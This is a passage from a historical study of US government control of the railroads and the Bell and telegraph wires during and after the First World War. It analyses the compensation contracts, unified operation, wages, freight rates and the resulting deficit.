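Congress gave the Railroad Administration an initial $500 million as a revolving fund, meaning that surplus earnings went back into it to be used again. The government drew on the fund to make up the rent when a railroad earned less than its standard return, and to lend money for improvements and equipment. It could also buy the railroads' securities, which helped weak companies refinance their debts.

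The arrangement depended on money coming in about as fast as it went out, but it came in more slowly. In January 1919 the Railroad Administration asked for another $750 million, but a Senate filibuster blocked the appropriation. The Administration then postponed paying its bills and called in loans. The War Department paid it $100 million without waiting for the usual vouchers. Some railroads received a total of $193 million in certificates of debt instead of cash, and borrowed against them at about 80 percent of face value from banks or from the War Finance Corporation, a federal lender. The $750 million became available on 1 July. The owners had a legal right to their rent throughout, but Congress could delay payment by not appropriating the money.

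### The AT&T contract

Congress set no formula for compensating the owners of the wires and appropriated no money. It left the President to determine just compensation, and in practice Burleson negotiated it with the companies. On 5 October 1918 he accepted a proposal that Vail had signed for the Bell System the day before. The Federal Communications Commission's *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937) reprints the proposal in full.

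Congress had based the railroads' rent on what they earned, but Burleson and Vail based Bell's on what it paid its investors. The government agreed to cover the interest on Bell securities in public hands, along with dividends at the average rate of 1915 to 1917, a total of $65,148,641 a year. It also agreed to pay for any new capital Bell raised at Burleson's request and any extra interest Bell incurred when it renewed old debts. The railroads' standard return included no protection against higher interest rates.

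The government also took over paying a fee of 4.5 percent of revenue that Bell's local companies had been paying to AT&T. In return, AT&T supplied telephone transmitters and receivers, the use of its patents, research, and engineering and legal advice. AT&T could invest any of the fee left over in its own property.

The most expensive term may have been the allowance for depreciation, the money a company sets aside to replace equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Burleson agreed to set aside 5.72 percent of the book value of Bell's plant each year, excluding land and rights of way. Any money left after replacements went into new Bell plant.

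Bell was defending a similar rate before state regulators at the time. In a case over telephone charges in Birmingham, Alabama, the company claimed 5.75 percent and the city argued for slightly less than 4. Hunt Chipley of Bell's southern company called the federal contract "a distinct triumph for Mr. Vail" in a letter to AT&T's general counsel, and wrote that it would help with the Alabama commission.

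Bell's depreciation allowance for the year of federal control was $60.2 million. At 4 percent, it would have been about $18 million lower, a difference larger than the $13.4 million by which Bell's earnings under federal control initially fell short of the promised payments. Birmingham's figure came from a party to a lawsuit and may have been too low for the whole Bell System, but the comparison shows how much of the telephone deficit depended on the depreciation rate in the contract.

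The government also bore the operating losses. It had to pay the system's operating expenses, cover court judgments arising from federal control, maintain pensions and return the property in equivalent condition. The Post Office even paid Bell's taxes, whereas the railroads had to pay their own war taxes.

Bell got better terms on unwanted improvements as well. If Burleson ordered an improvement that AT&T had not approved, the government paid for it. When federal control ended, the ICC would appraise the improvement's value to the local company, which would repay that amount over twenty years at 5 percent interest. A railroad generally owed the full wartime price for such improvements.

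In 1920 Burleson told Congress that the government had paid the telephone and telegraph companies less than the railroad formula would have given them. He calculated that the 108 companies with contracts, which owned about 94 percent of the property, had received 93.82 percent of what they would have under that formula. Burleson was asking for $14 million to cover the deficit at the time, and he counted depreciation as part of the compensation, so the figure is hardly neutral. Even if it is right, it compares only the size of the payments, and much of Bell's advantage came from passing risks to the government. In 1937 the staff of the Federal Communications Commission blamed the poor financial results on the compensation contract and the way the Post Office had organized its control, and found no evidence that the government had run the telephones inefficiently.

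Burleson was less generous to Postal Telegraph, whose owners, the Mackay companies, never reached an agreement with him. He awarded them $1.68 million a year. They insisted on keeping their entire net revenue of $3.8 million, and the government sued them for the difference.

### Who bore the risk

The owners kept their stocks and bonds as well as legal title to the property. The railroad contract barred either side from using its terms as evidence in a later dispute over the line's value or purchase, so signing did not weaken an owner's position if the government tried to buy the line.

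During federal control, the owners had little financial reason to oppose a wage increase, because the government paid for it. The Treasury absorbed the railroads' operating deficit, which Hines in April 1920 put at about $900 million. But the owners did have to worry about the condition of the property when they got it back, and whether the rates then in force would cover the wages they inherited.

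The government had little reason to invest for the long term. The Railroad Administration approved cost-saving improvements only if the savings were likely to repay the cost before federal control ended. After the armistice it spent as little as possible on new projects, and by the summer of 1919 it was starting none. This made sense for a temporary operator, but it did little for a network that had entered the war short of terminals and yard track.

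## Running the railroads as one system

The Railroad Administration could build very little new track during the war, so it had to get more out of the existing railroads. Unlike the War Board, it could send one company's freight over a rival's line, or a broken engine to a rival's repair shop, without worrying about which company would lose money.

### The chain of command

McAdoo ran the railroads from Washington through a small staff of division directors, most of whom came from the industry. He divided the country into seven regions and put an experienced railroad executive in charge of each (McAdoo, 1918, *Report to the President*). Below the regional directors, federal managers ran the larger railroads or groups of smaller ones. In each main rail center and port, a terminal manager controlled every company's terminals.

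McAdoo drew the regions to follow traffic instead of state borders. For example, the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore & Ohio both passed through the Pittsburgh area, where factories produced so much freight that the lines often jammed. He put their tracks east of the Ohio River in one region and those west of it in another. He wanted fast traffic between Chicago and the East to use more northerly lines, leaving the Pittsburgh lines free for local freight.

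Federal control largely kept the same railroad managers but made them answer to the government instead of the companies. Regional directors and federal managers had to resign from the railroad companies, on the principle that "no man can serve two masters." Corporate officers who stayed with the companies looked after the stockholders and creditors and had no say in running trains. Many railroad presidents became federal managers of their own lines, but Dixon reports that the government sometimes chose a subordinate instead because it trusted his loyalty more. He credits McAdoo with choosing men of the highest standing and keeping politics out of the appointments.

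McAdoo also boasted of saving $4.6 million a year on senior salaries. He said that 1,925 officials were doing work that had taken 2,325 under private control, but his count left out 136 officials in Washington and the regional offices, so the real reduction was 264. Dixon adds that the companies kept paying most of the officers who left the operating payroll. Even the $4.6 million McAdoo claimed was no more than a tenth of one percent of operating expenses.

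### Permits

The railroads could usually move freight faster than anyone could unload it. Shippers loaded cars whether or not the receiver was ready. At one point, contractors had ordered over 5,000 more carloads of piling than the Hog Island shipyard near Philadelphia could accept. Exporters had a particular reason to hurry, since foreign buyers usually paid them as soon as the goods were on the cars.

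When a terminal became crowded, railroads traditionally declared an embargo, refusing freight bound for it. This pushed the jam back along the line, and the waiting freight arrived in a wave when the embargo ended.

The Railroad Administration introduced a permit system. Railroads could not accept shipments covered by the system without a permit, and the Administration issued one only if the receiver could unload the freight without delaying the cars. Suppose a mill wanted to send fifty carloads of steel to New York for export. Before permits, it could load the cars at once and leave them standing near the harbor for weeks. With permits, the steel stayed at the mill until a ship was almost certain to be available, so other shippers could use the cars in the meantime.

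At first, permits covered only war traffic. The Administration later applied them to all exports through Atlantic, Gulf and Pacific ports, and to domestic freight for New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore. It also used them to steady the flow of wheat and hogs to market. In June 1918 the Army, the Navy and the Railroad Administration set up an Exports Control Committee, which included representatives of the Allies and the shipping authorities. The committee chose the port for each export shipment and tried to keep any one port from filling up.

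Dixon believes that only the permit system made it possible to handle the immense war traffic without congestion. Shippers were unenthusiastic about permits, which they saw as embargoes under another name, and worried that officials could use them to favor one firm over another. The Exports Control Committee deserves less credit than the permits. McAdoo reports that the great eastern jam had practically cleared by 1 May, about six weeks before the committee was formed, so the committee can only have helped to prevent another one. Dixon thinks the committee didn't have much influence because the war ended only five months after it was formed.

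### Shared terminals, repair shops and cars

Before federal control, several railroads often served the same factory, and moving cars between their yards wasted time. In Chicago, as many as nineteen railroads served a single plant or district. The new terminal managers tried to send each car directly to the right yard and have as few companies as possible handle it. They also got coal producers to name the final customer before shipping. Dealers had previously redirected nearly all the coal reaching Chicago after it arrived, but in August 1918, 66 percent of it went straight from the mine to the consumer.

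The Administration opened the Pennsylvania Railroad's station in Manhattan to trains of the Baltimore & Ohio, whose passengers had previously crossed the Hudson by ferry. When ice blocked New York Harbor, it sent coal for Long Island through the Pennsylvania's passenger tunnels, which the company's franchise would not have allowed under private operation. In Nevada, it used two companies' single tracks as one double-track line for 185 miles. These measures made better use of existing track but could not add yards in cities that had no room for them.

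The repair shops had a more urgent problem, because many worn-out locomotives failed in the cold. Between 28 December and 5 January, 133 locomotives froze at the Baltimore & Ohio's Philadelphia terminal alone. On the Chesapeake & Ohio, 189 coal mines closed because the railroad had too few working engines to move their cars.

Inspectors found that the country had enough repair shops but broken engines were unevenly distributed among them. The Administration began sending locomotives to the nearest shop with room, regardless of who owned it. During 1918 it sent 2,065 locomotives to other companies' shops for heavy repairs. The number of engines repaired each week rose by about 21 percent, and by the end of the year 1,189 engines were ready in reserve, compared with none a year earlier.

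Longer hours could account for most of the increase in repairs, which McAdoo attributes to the coordination of shop work. The shop unions had agreed to suspend their limits on working hours, and many men were working sixty or seventy hours a week. McAdoo puts the average increase in shop hours at 16 percent in one passage and about 20 percent in another. But sharing the shops ensured that the extra hours went to the engines that needed them.

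The Administration also treated freight cars as a common supply, extending what the War Board had begun with boxcars. It abolished the daily rent that railroads paid for one another's cars and sent empty cars wherever shippers needed them. But each railroad had bought cars to suit its own traffic, and it repaired them best in its own shops. Normally about half of all cars were on their owners' lines, but after a year of federal operation little more than a quarter were. Coal cars that the eastern railroads needed had ended up in the West, and boxcars that the western grain railroads needed were in the East. The government began sending cars home three months before federal control ended, but by the end of 1920 only a third had returned to their owners' lines.

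### Shorter routes and fewer passenger trains

Shippers had a legal right to choose the route for their freight, and competing railroads had often hauled it over longer routes to keep the revenue. In his first general order, on 29 December 1917, McAdoo told managers to ignore these choices whenever another route was more efficient. One new route from Los Angeles to Dallas and Fort Worth was more than 500 miles shorter than one shippers had often used. In the Northwest, managers rerouted almost 35,000 carloads over five months, saving an average of 116 miles on each.

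Sending freight over the most direct lines had a small total effect. Dixon finds that even by the officials' own estimates, it saved less than one percent of the miles that freight cars traveled in any region. In the East, the policy sometimes overcrowded those lines, and managers had to send freight by longer routes.

The cuts in passenger service were much larger. Rival companies had been running half-empty trains between the same cities at the same hours, including two twenty-hour trains from New York to Chicago that left and arrived together. The Administration canceled some of the duplicates and spread out the departure times of the rest. It also let passengers use their tickets on any competing line. These cuts saved about 67 million train-miles a year, a little over a tenth of the national total, and freed crews, engines and track for freight and troops. McAdoo had hoped the number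 of passengers would fall, but passenger travel was 8 percent higher in 1918 than in 1917, so the trains were very crowded.

### Coal and food

In late 1917, mining companies were selling coal far outside their usual markets, and trains carrying similar coal passed each other in opposite directions. On 1 April 1918, the Railroad Administration and the Fuel Administration, the wartime agency for coal, assigned each soft-coal district east of the Rockies a territory to sell in. Coal could leave its territory only with a permit, which the Fuel Administration issued for special grades. The plan shortened hauls and kept eastern coal in the East for war industries, but it forced some customers to use unfamiliar coal.

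In January 1918 the railroads loaded about 65,000 fewer cars of soft coal than a year earlier. From February through October they loaded more each month than in the same month of 1917, and their total for the first ten months of the year was about 37 million tons higher. At the Lake Erie ports, where ships collected coal for the Northwest, the average delay per car fell from 2.3 days in the 1917 season to 1.45 days in 1918. By the summer, according to McAdoo, the railroads were often delivering empty cars faster than the mines could fill them.

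The railroads' contribution to the coal increase is hard to isolate, because soft-coal production had already grown by about 12 percent in 1917. The improvement on the lakes had also begun that year, when railroads, coal producers and shipping companies first cooperated under a single private organization.

The food shipments are more convincing evidence of what central control could do. The Allies were expecting 1.16 million tons of American food a month, but they got about 750,000 tons in January 1918, and February was on course for only 500,000. The Administration then gave priority to moving empty boxcars from the East and South to the western grain states. By 15 March the North Atlantic ports held more food than the Allied ships could carry, with 6,318 carloads left over, not counting grain. Voluntary cooperation might have achieved this too, but the railroads that gave up their empty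 cars would have had to turn away their own business.

The railroads also carried about 4.3 million troops in the first half of 1918, compared with almost 1.9 million under the War Board in 1917. The increase mostly reflects the growth of the Army, but the railroads handled the additional troops while clearing the freight jam.

### Standard locomotives and cars

American railroads reportedly owned 2,023 styles of freight car and almost as many kinds of locomotive. This variety slowed repairs when equipment broke down away from its owner's lines. One railroad ran up more than $4,800 in rent on a leased locomotive while waiting for a part that cost no more than $30.

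The Administration's engineers drew up twelve standard types of freight car and six types of locomotive, each in a light and a heavy version. The 1,930 locomotives and 100,000 cars it ordered followed these designs. Standard designs let factories reuse drawings and patterns and railroads swap parts. McAdoo reports that one manufacturer's shops built 101 locomotives of individual design in five weeks of the summer of 1918, then 163 standard ones in five weeks that autumn. He warned that such a large improvement might not last.

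Many railroad engineers thought the policy went too far, especially for locomotives. A locomotive rarely left its own railroad, and the best design depended on that railroad's hills, curves, fuel, bridges and turntable size, so an engine that was quick to build could still be inefficient to run. Dixon considers this a fair objection but sees a stronger case for standard freight cars, which traveled all over the country and needed repairs wherever they were.

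The companies accepted most of the locomotives and resisted the cars most. But they all objected to the wartime prices, which were unrelated to the quality of the designs, so their protests are weak evidence that standard cars were a bad idea.

The new equipment came too late to do much for the war effort. The first standard locomotive left the factory on 4 July 1918, four months before the armistice, and by then the great jam was over. The Railroad Administration spent $357 million on new equipment in 1918 and 1919, two thirds of it in 1919, according to Cunningham (1929) in *Transportation*. The engines that helped in the first winter came from other sources, including 200 locomotives from an order for Russia that the manufacturers could not deliver. The Administration fitted these with wide tires because Russian tracks were wider than American ones.

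### The operating record

The clearest achievement was ending the freight jam. McAdoo reports that the excess of about 180,000 loaded cars on the eastern lines had disappeared by September 1918. Cunningham confirms that the railroads also carried more traffic in 1918 than in any previous year.

McAdoo supported his case by comparing April 1918 with April 1917. Freight traffic rose 8.9 percent, from 31.5 billion to 34.3 billion ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). The average trainload rose from 651 tons to 696, and the average carload from 25.7 tons to 29.4.

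This comparison overstates the Railroad Administration's gains, because McAdoo's figures include whatever the War Board's campaign for heavier loading achieved after April 1917. Dixon calls the heavier loads of 1918 and 1919 the direct result of the War Board's pioneering work, but that may give the War Board too much credit. At Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, the average load rose from 25.7 tons in July 1917, when the campaign was already under way, to 30.2 tons in July 1918.

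The early months of 1917 were also a poor standard for judging the improvement in early 1918, because the railroads were already congested. *Our Railroads To-Morrow* (Hungerford, 1922) cites a Boston Chamber of Commerce survey of 2,625 carloads, nearly all from western grain markets, that arrived an average of about 26 days late.

Yearly averages avoid some of these problems. Dixon prints figures for how far a freight car traveled each day and how much it carried:

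| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per car per day | 26.1 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| Tons per car | 27.0 | 29.1 | 27.8 |

Cars moved more slowly in 1918 than in 1917 but carried heavier loads. Multiplying speed by load gives a rough measure of the work each car did, assuming the share of cars running empty stayed the same. By this measure, the average car did about 3 percent more work in 1918 than in 1917, and about 9 percent less in 1919. The 1918 gain was modest, but that year's figure includes the severe weather of January and February.

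It is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to unified operation, because the weather improved over the same period. McAdoo called the winter of 1917–18 the most severe in railroad history. It lasted until well into March, and the jam had cleared by May, so some of the improvement would have come with the spring anyway. But the weather cannot explain all of it, because the jam had begun before the worst of the cold, and coal loadings recovered in February, while the weather was still bad.

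The decline in 1919 is not a fair test of unified operation either, because traffic fell sharply after the armistice and steel and coal strikes disrupted it again in the autumn. The government was also giving up many of its wartime methods. It ended the coal zones on 1 February 1919 and had restored about 11 million train-miles of passenger service by the end of June. Many of the best executives returned to private companies. Dixon describes 1919 as "a period of slow disintegration" for the cooperative program.

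### The verdicts of McAdoo, Hines, Cunningham and Dixon

McAdoo, Hines, Cunningham, and Dixon all agreed that unified operation got the railroads through the emergency of 1918. McAdoo and Hines were defending their own work, and Cunningham had some stake because he had developed the Railroad Administration's system of operating statistics. Dixon, who judged the first year a success "on the whole," had less at stake and often criticized McAdoo, so his agreement counts for more.

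They disagreed more about efficiency. McAdoo published precise figures for the savings from closing ticket offices, canceling trains and shortening routes. Dixon accepted that some of these savings were real but thought the total almost impossible to measure, because officials were comparing actual costs with a guess about what private companies would have spent. The officials also left out the inconvenience to shippers. Dixon believed McAdoo stressed economy largely for political reasons. In October 1918 McAdoo told his regional directors to explain the advantages of federal operation to local businesses.

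In his final report, which Dixon quotes, Hines wrote that unification had let the railroads handle the busy periods of 1919 "with a minimum of congestion" and had dealt with the coal strike better than private managers could have. He also praised the railroads' performance in the difficult winter that followed, which official records ranked as the worst in thirty-six years. Hungerford, however, reports long delays that winter. In early 1920 one boxcar took forty days to get from Boston to Chicago and another took fifty, on a trip that should have taken two weeks. These delays suggest that unified control could not keep freight moving everywhere in severe weather, although two cars are very little evidence about a national system.

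Private operation was not obviously better at first. Cunningham reports that heavy traffic in 1920 brought car shortages, serious delays and poor service. The railroads may have suffered from losing the advantages of unified control. But they were also still recovering from it, because it had left most of their cars on other companies' lines.

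## Railroad wages, rates and the deficit

The Railroad Administration ran at a loss in both 1918 and 1919. It raised wages and paid wartime prices for coal and materials, but it did not raise rates enough to cover these costs. Critics took the loss as proof that the government had managed the railroads badly, while Hines argued that private companies would have cost the public more.

### The wage order of May 1918

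Railroad workers were already pressing for higher pay when the government took over. War factories paid better, and Dixon reports that some railroads replaced their mechanics two or three times in a year. On 1 December 1917, two of the four brotherhoods that represented train crews asked almost every railroad in the country for raises of about 40 percent.

In January 1918 McAdoo appointed a four-man Railroad Wage Commission, led by Secretary of the Interior Franklin Lane, to study railroad pay. To calm the workers in the meantime, the Administration promised that any raise would be backdated to 1 January. The commission found that 80 percent of railroad employees earned no more than $100 a month and that fewer than 3 percent earned between $150 and $250. It based its recommendations on the rise in the cost of living since December 1915 and proposed the largest percentage raises for the lowest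 paid.

Anyone who had earned less than $46 a month in December 1915 would get $20 more, and those who had earned between $46 and $50 would get 43 percent more. The percentage then shrank as pay rose, until a man who had earned $249 would get one dollar and a man who had earned $250 would get nothing. The commission subtracted any raise a worker had received since 1915. A laborer who had earned $50 was due $21.50 more, but if his railroad had already raised his pay by $10, he would get only $11.50.

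McAdoo adopted most of this scale in General Order No. 27, on 25 May 1918. He added a minimum raise of 2.5 cents an hour for common laborers and ordered that women and Black employees receive the same pay as white men for similar work. He admitted that the railroads had not generally paid Black workers equally before.

The order left many workers dissatisfied, especially those whose earlier raises the commission had subtracted. It also did little to match the wages in competing industries. McAdoo therefore set up a Board of Railroad Wages and Working Conditions, with three members from labor and three from management, to hear further claims and advise him. The board's recommendations led to one raise after another. The Administration estimated what each would add to yearly operating expenses, in figures that Dixon reprints:

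| Employees | In effect from | Yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| All earning under $250 a month (General Order No. 27) | January 1918 | 360 |
| Shop workers | January 1918 | 209 |
| Track workers and clerks | September 1918 | 190 |
| Station agents and telegraph operators | October 1918 | 25 |
| Police, dining-car and sleeping-car staff | January 1919 | 8 |
| Train crews | January 1919 | 60 |
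| Shop workers, second raise | May 1919 | 50 |
| Freight train crews, overtime | December 1919 | 38 |
| Track workers and clerks, overtime and other changes | December 1919 and January 1920 | 25 |
| Total | | 965 |

More than half of the total took effect on 1 January 1918, nearly six months before the Administration raised its rates.

### The eight-hour day and the national agreements

The Wage Commission had advised against changing working hours during the war, but McAdoo made eight hours the basic day for railroad workers in general. Train crews already had it under the Adamson Act. A day's pay now covered eight hours, and the railroad paid extra if someone worked longer. At first many workers got only their ordinary hourly rate for overtime. Shop workers won time and a half in the summer of 1918, and the Administration gradually extended it to other groups.

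By early 1920, average hourly pay had roughly doubled since 1913 and 1914, according to Hines's final report. Earnings rose less because people worked fewer hours. If a man went from a ten-hour day at 25 cents an hour to an eight-hour day at 50 cents, his daily pay rose from $2.50 to $4.00, or 60 percent.

The unions also gained a secure place on the railroads. The Administration forbade managers to discriminate against union members but did not require anyone to join. McAdoo chose W. S. Carter, president of the firemen's brotherhood, to run the Division of Labor. Unions spread to railroads that had kept them out.

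Disputes that local managers and union representatives could not settle went to boards of adjustment, which had equal numbers from each side and no neutral member. The boards heard several thousand cases and reached agreement in practically all of them. Dixon thinks they succeeded because their members knew the complicated pay rules well and could only interpret existing agreements. He warns that a similar board with power to set wages could pass the cost on to the public.

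In the last months of federal control, the Administration signed national agreements with five groups of employees. Each set the same working rules for an occupation across the country, whatever the local conditions. The shop workers' agreement took effect on 20 October 1919, and agreements for track workers, clerks, firemen and oilers, and signalmen followed between December and 1 February 1920. Wilson had already said that the railroads would go back to their owners, and the government signed three of the five agreements after his proclamation of 24 December set their return for 1 March.

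The owners inherited rules they had not negotiated. Cunningham (1921), in *The Railroads under Government Operation*, criticized the "extreme standardization of wages" and argued that settling disputes centrally had weakened discipline. Dixon agreed about local discipline and thought the railroad unions had gained more in twenty-six months than in all their previous history. But the agreements cannot explain much of the deficit, because the first applied for only about the last four months of federal control. Earlier orders on hours and overtime cost far more.

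### The rate increase of 1918

McAdoo announced higher rates and higher wages at the same time. General Order No. 28 raised freight rates by 25 percent from 25 June 1918. From 10 June, it raised passenger fares to 3 cents a mile wherever they had been lower, and commuter fares by 10 percent. A North Dakota court described the order in the same terms in *State v. Northern Pacific Railway Co*.

The 28 percent often cited for this increase is Hines's estimate of the actual average rise in freight rates. It exceeded 25 percent because McAdoo also changed minimum charges and the way the rates applied. Hines estimated that passenger fares rose about 18 percent on average, excluding an extra charge for sleeping and parlor cars that the Administration dropped in December 1918.

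Private companies had spent months pressing the ICC for much smaller rate increases. McAdoo consulted the ICC but held no public hearings, and Dixon suspects that he acted quickly to prevent a public debate. McAdoo expected the new rates to bring in about as much as the higher wages and prices would cost, though he called this assumption "more or less conjectural."

The rate increase may have been large enough for 1918, but it came too late, because the railroads paid the new wages for the whole year and collected the new rates for only half of it. Hines argued that if the new rates had started on 1 January, as the new wages did, the railroads would have earned their full rent in 1918 and stayed even until 1 October 1919.

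A rough calculation supports him. The large railroads took in $3,458 million from freight and $1,033 million from passengers in 1918. If traffic was about the same in both halves of the year and higher rates would not have driven business away, the delay cost them around $500 million. Their income in 1918 fell $212 million short of the rent the government owed, so without the delay they would have carried a surplus of nearly $300 million into 1919.

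### The refusal to raise rates in 1919

In January 1919 McAdoo told Congress that the deficit would disappear as conditions returned to normal and that the government might even be able to reduce rates. Dixon finds little justification for his "amazing optimism."

Traffic fell sharply after the armistice. In February 1919 an average of 451,026 freight cars stood idle each day, the most on record. Railroads still had to maintain track and staff stations, so expenses did not fall nearly as fast as revenue. Expenses were over 92 percent of revenue that month. The share fell to 76 percent in August as business revived, but passed 90 percent again in December after the steel and coal strikes.

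Hines could have raised rates under the Federal Control Act but chose not to, giving several reasons that Dixon summarizes. The 1918 increase had disturbed the relationships among thousands of individual rates, and the Administration was still repairing them. Another increase would unsettle business, encourage merchants to raise prices by more than the extra freight cost, and make wage demands harder to resist. For much of the year it was also unclear whether the railroads would need the money once traffic recovered.

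Late in the year, Hines had another reason to delay a rate increase. The railroads would soon return to private owners, who would need higher rates than the government did, and he thought one large increase would be better for the public than two in quick succession. Given the public mood, he also felt he would have to ask the ICC to approve any increase, which would take time.

The government was just as reluctant to raise wages again. In August 1919 about 200,000 shop workers and enginehouse laborers struck without their unions' permission, and freight almost stopped on some railroads. Wilson refused general raises until it was clear whether the high cost of living would last. The Attorney General was promising to bring prices down by prosecuting profiteers, but prices did not fall. In early 1920 Wilson told the unions to wait until the railroads returned to private owners, so a year's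 worth of wage claims passed to the companies along with the old rates.

The decision to hold rates down made freight much cheaper relative to other goods. Dixon prints the following index numbers, in which the 1913 level is 100:

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average freight charge per ton-mile | 100 | 118 | 135 | 146 |
| Wholesale prices | 176 | 196 | 212 | 243 |

Since taxpayers made up the difference, they were in effect subsidizing shippers. Some people thought this didn't matter, because the public would pay either way. Dixon disagreed, because taxes and freight charges are not spread across the public in the same way. He saw some justification for spreading a war cost widely through taxes, but thought it more businesslike for an industry to cover its own costs and for its customers to see what the service cost.

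### The deficit and the final bill

The yearly accounts of the large railroads appear in *Railway earnings in 1919*. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the rent is the standard return:

| | Test-period average | 1918 | 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3,395 | 4,927 | 5,184 |
| Operating expenses | 2,297 | 4,017 | 4,420 |
| Taxes, equipment rents and bad debts | 193 | 216 | 248 |
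| Income left | 905 | 693 | 516 |
| Rent owed | | 905 | 905 |
| Shortfall | | 212 | 389 |

Revenue in 1919 was 53 percent above the test-period average, but operating expenses were 92 percent above it. The table slightly understates the shortfalls because it omits the cost of the Railroad Administration and the extra rent the government owed on new investments. The losses were uneven. Of 203 railroads, 76 earned more than their standard return in 1918, and only 44 did in 1919.

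The large railroads accounted for $678 million of the $900 million loss that Hines estimated in April 1920. Smaller railroads, sleeping cars, refrigerator cars and steamships lost $43 million, and the express company, which carried parcels by rail, lost $38 million. Interest and other debt adjustments came to $40 million, and the Administration's own expenses to $14 million. Another $85 million went to replace the fuel, rails and other supplies that the government had taken over in 1918 and had to return in kind at higher prices.

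The estimate kept growing as claims came in. In May 1921 a later Director General, James C. Davis, put the operating loss at more than $1.2 billion. He had added money for the short lines, personal injuries, a 1918 forest fire in Minnesota, and maintenance that the government had neglected.

Davis gave President Calvin Coolidge a revised estimate in the mid-1920s, when the accounts were nearly closed. As Time reported it, expenses had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million during federal control. The government had spent another $536 million guaranteeing the railroads' earnings for six months after it returned them, for a total of about $1.66 billion.

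The railroads also claimed $768 million for neglected maintenance, but they had settled earlier claims for about 30 cents on the dollar. Adding the full $768 million to the cost of federal operation would therefore overstate it, and might count some of the money twice, because Davis's 1921 estimate of the operating loss already allowed for maintenance claims.

### Did government management cause the loss?

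Railroad operating expenses were already rising as a share of revenue before the government took over. They took 65.5 percent of revenue in 1916 and 70.5 percent in 1917, under private management, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. Under federal operation, they took 81.6 percent in 1918 and 85.5 percent in 1919. The earlier rise complicates the simplest case against the government, which is that the railroads made money before it took over and lost money afterwards.

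Low rates alone are enough to explain the 1919 shortfall. The large railroads earned $3,657 million from freight that year, so freight rates about 11 percent higher would have covered the $389 million shortfall if traffic had held up. The average freight charge would then have been about 50 percent above its 1913 level, while wholesale prices had more than doubled.

This comparison makes the Railroad Administration look somewhat better than it was. The rent was fixed in dollars, so inflation reduced its real value at the owners' expense. The government also held down its 1919 expenses by cutting maintenance. Higher rates would only have moved the cost from taxpayers to shippers, without showing that the cost was reasonable.

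Whether the deficit was reasonable depends largely on wages. The Administration's raises cost up to $965 million a year, far more than the shortfall, so the railroads would have met their rent easily without them. But no manager could have kept the 1917 wage scale while war factories were hiring away the mechanics. Hines pointed out that hourly pay had risen by about 120 percent in iron and steel since 1913 and 1914, compared with about 100 percent on the railroads. Dixon also considered the railroad raises inevitable, and moderate compared with those in other industries.

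The Administration's raises also made up less than half of the increase in expenses. In 1919 the large railroads spent $2,123 million more on operations than in an average test year. Even over a full year, all the raises it had put into effect by that summer would have cost about $900 million. The rest came from more expensive coal and materials, heavier traffic and raises that private companies had granted before 1918.

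The government's choices affected how wages rose more than whether they rose. Hines conceded that applying one pay scale to the whole country gave some workers unusually large increases. Private managers might have resisted the national rules, or bargained for something in return. Dixon blamed the deficit "to a large degree" on the government's labor policy combined with its unwillingness to raise rates. The figures better support the part about rates, since nobody has shown how much less a realistic private wage settlement would have cost.

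Critics also accused the government of carrying several hundred thousand unnecessary employees. The workforce did grow, from 1.72 million in 1917 to 1.89 million in 1919. But the average employee's month fell from 261 hours to 226, and the total number of hours worked fell by about 5 percent. Dixon reprints Hines's comparison of hours with traffic, in which 1916 is 100:

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
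| Hours worked | 104.2 | 108.7 | 98.8 |
| Freight (ton-miles) | 108.3 | 111.2 | 100.2 |
| Passengers (passenger-miles) | 113.8 | 122.9 | 133.6 |

Railroad employees worked slightly fewer hours in 1919 than in 1916, but they moved the same amount of freight and carried a third more passengers. This is hard to reconcile with a huge surplus of labor. It does not prove that the work was as good, because a railroad can save hours by postponing track repairs and crowding its passenger trains. Dixon saw a noticeable decline in morale and efficiency in 1919, when employees did not know who would run the railroads the following year. Hines thought efficiency had declined even more in other industries.

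Hines went further and claimed that federal control had cost "considerably less" than private control would have. He argued that sharing equipment and terminals saved money, and that the public paid less in rates and taxes combined than it would have paid in rates alone if private companies had raised them enough to protect their credit. He could not prove this, because nobody knew what the companies would have spent. Dixon called the question idle because he did not think private operation could have worked at all in 1918. He also doubted that the companies would have done materially better than the government after the armistice.

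### The evidence from 1920

The results after private managers took over on 1 March 1920 are the best check on these arguments. For the first six months, the managers charged the rates they had inherited, and the government guaranteed the income of any railroad that accepted its terms. The large railroads that accepted had an operating deficit of more than $250 million over those months, before any government payments. Under federal control in 1919, the large railroads had earned $516 million, though that was too little to cover their rent. For 1920 as a whole, operating expenses were 94.3 percent of revenue.

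The losses continued under private management, but its first six months were not a fair trial. The companies had inherited the government's wage scale and national agreements, their cars were scattered over the country, and unauthorized strikes broke out again. The Railroad Labor Board, a new federal body, also raised wages in 1920. The guarantee weakened the companies' incentive to economize, since the Treasury would cover the cost, and the ICC had to decide how much maintenance they could charge to the guarantee. Thirty-nine large railroads declined the guarantee, so the deficit figure leaves them out, and they may well have been among the more profitable.

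The need for higher rates was clear almost immediately. On 19 March 1920, less than three weeks after the return, an item in Railway Age's *St. Paul Opens New Electrified Section* reported a prediction of a 25 percent increase. The ICC approved a large increase in July, and it took effect in August. The average charge for carrying a ton of freight one mile rose about 30 percent, from 0.973 cents in 1919 to 1.263 cents in November 1920.

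That was nearly three times the increase that would have covered the 1919 shortfall. Some of it paid for the new wage award and another year of inflation, so the full increase does not measure how far the government had undercharged. Hines was right that the private owners would need a larger increase than he did. But because he waited, shippers faced the whole increase at once, and the Treasury covered the railroads' losses until then.

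## The Post Office and the telephone and telegraph companies

When the Post Office took over the telephone and telegraph lines, it had no experience of running a telephone network and no staff for it. Burleson therefore left the companies' managers in place and tried to set policy from above, but within five months he had handed much of the policymaking to them too.

### Who ran the wires

On 23 July 1918, the day after Wilson's proclamation, Burleson created a four-man Wire Control Board, which he chaired. The other members were John Koons, his chief assistant; William Lamar, the Post Office's solicitor; and David Lewis, the former congressman who had argued for postalization in 1913. Burleson was to work with Koons on organization, Lewis on operations and Lamar on finance. Three economists and statisticians, a consulting engineer and a few accountants assisted the board. According to Burleson's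 final report, which the Federal Communications Commission reprints, administering the wires cost about $176,000 in all, a tiny fraction of what the Railroad Administration spent on administration.

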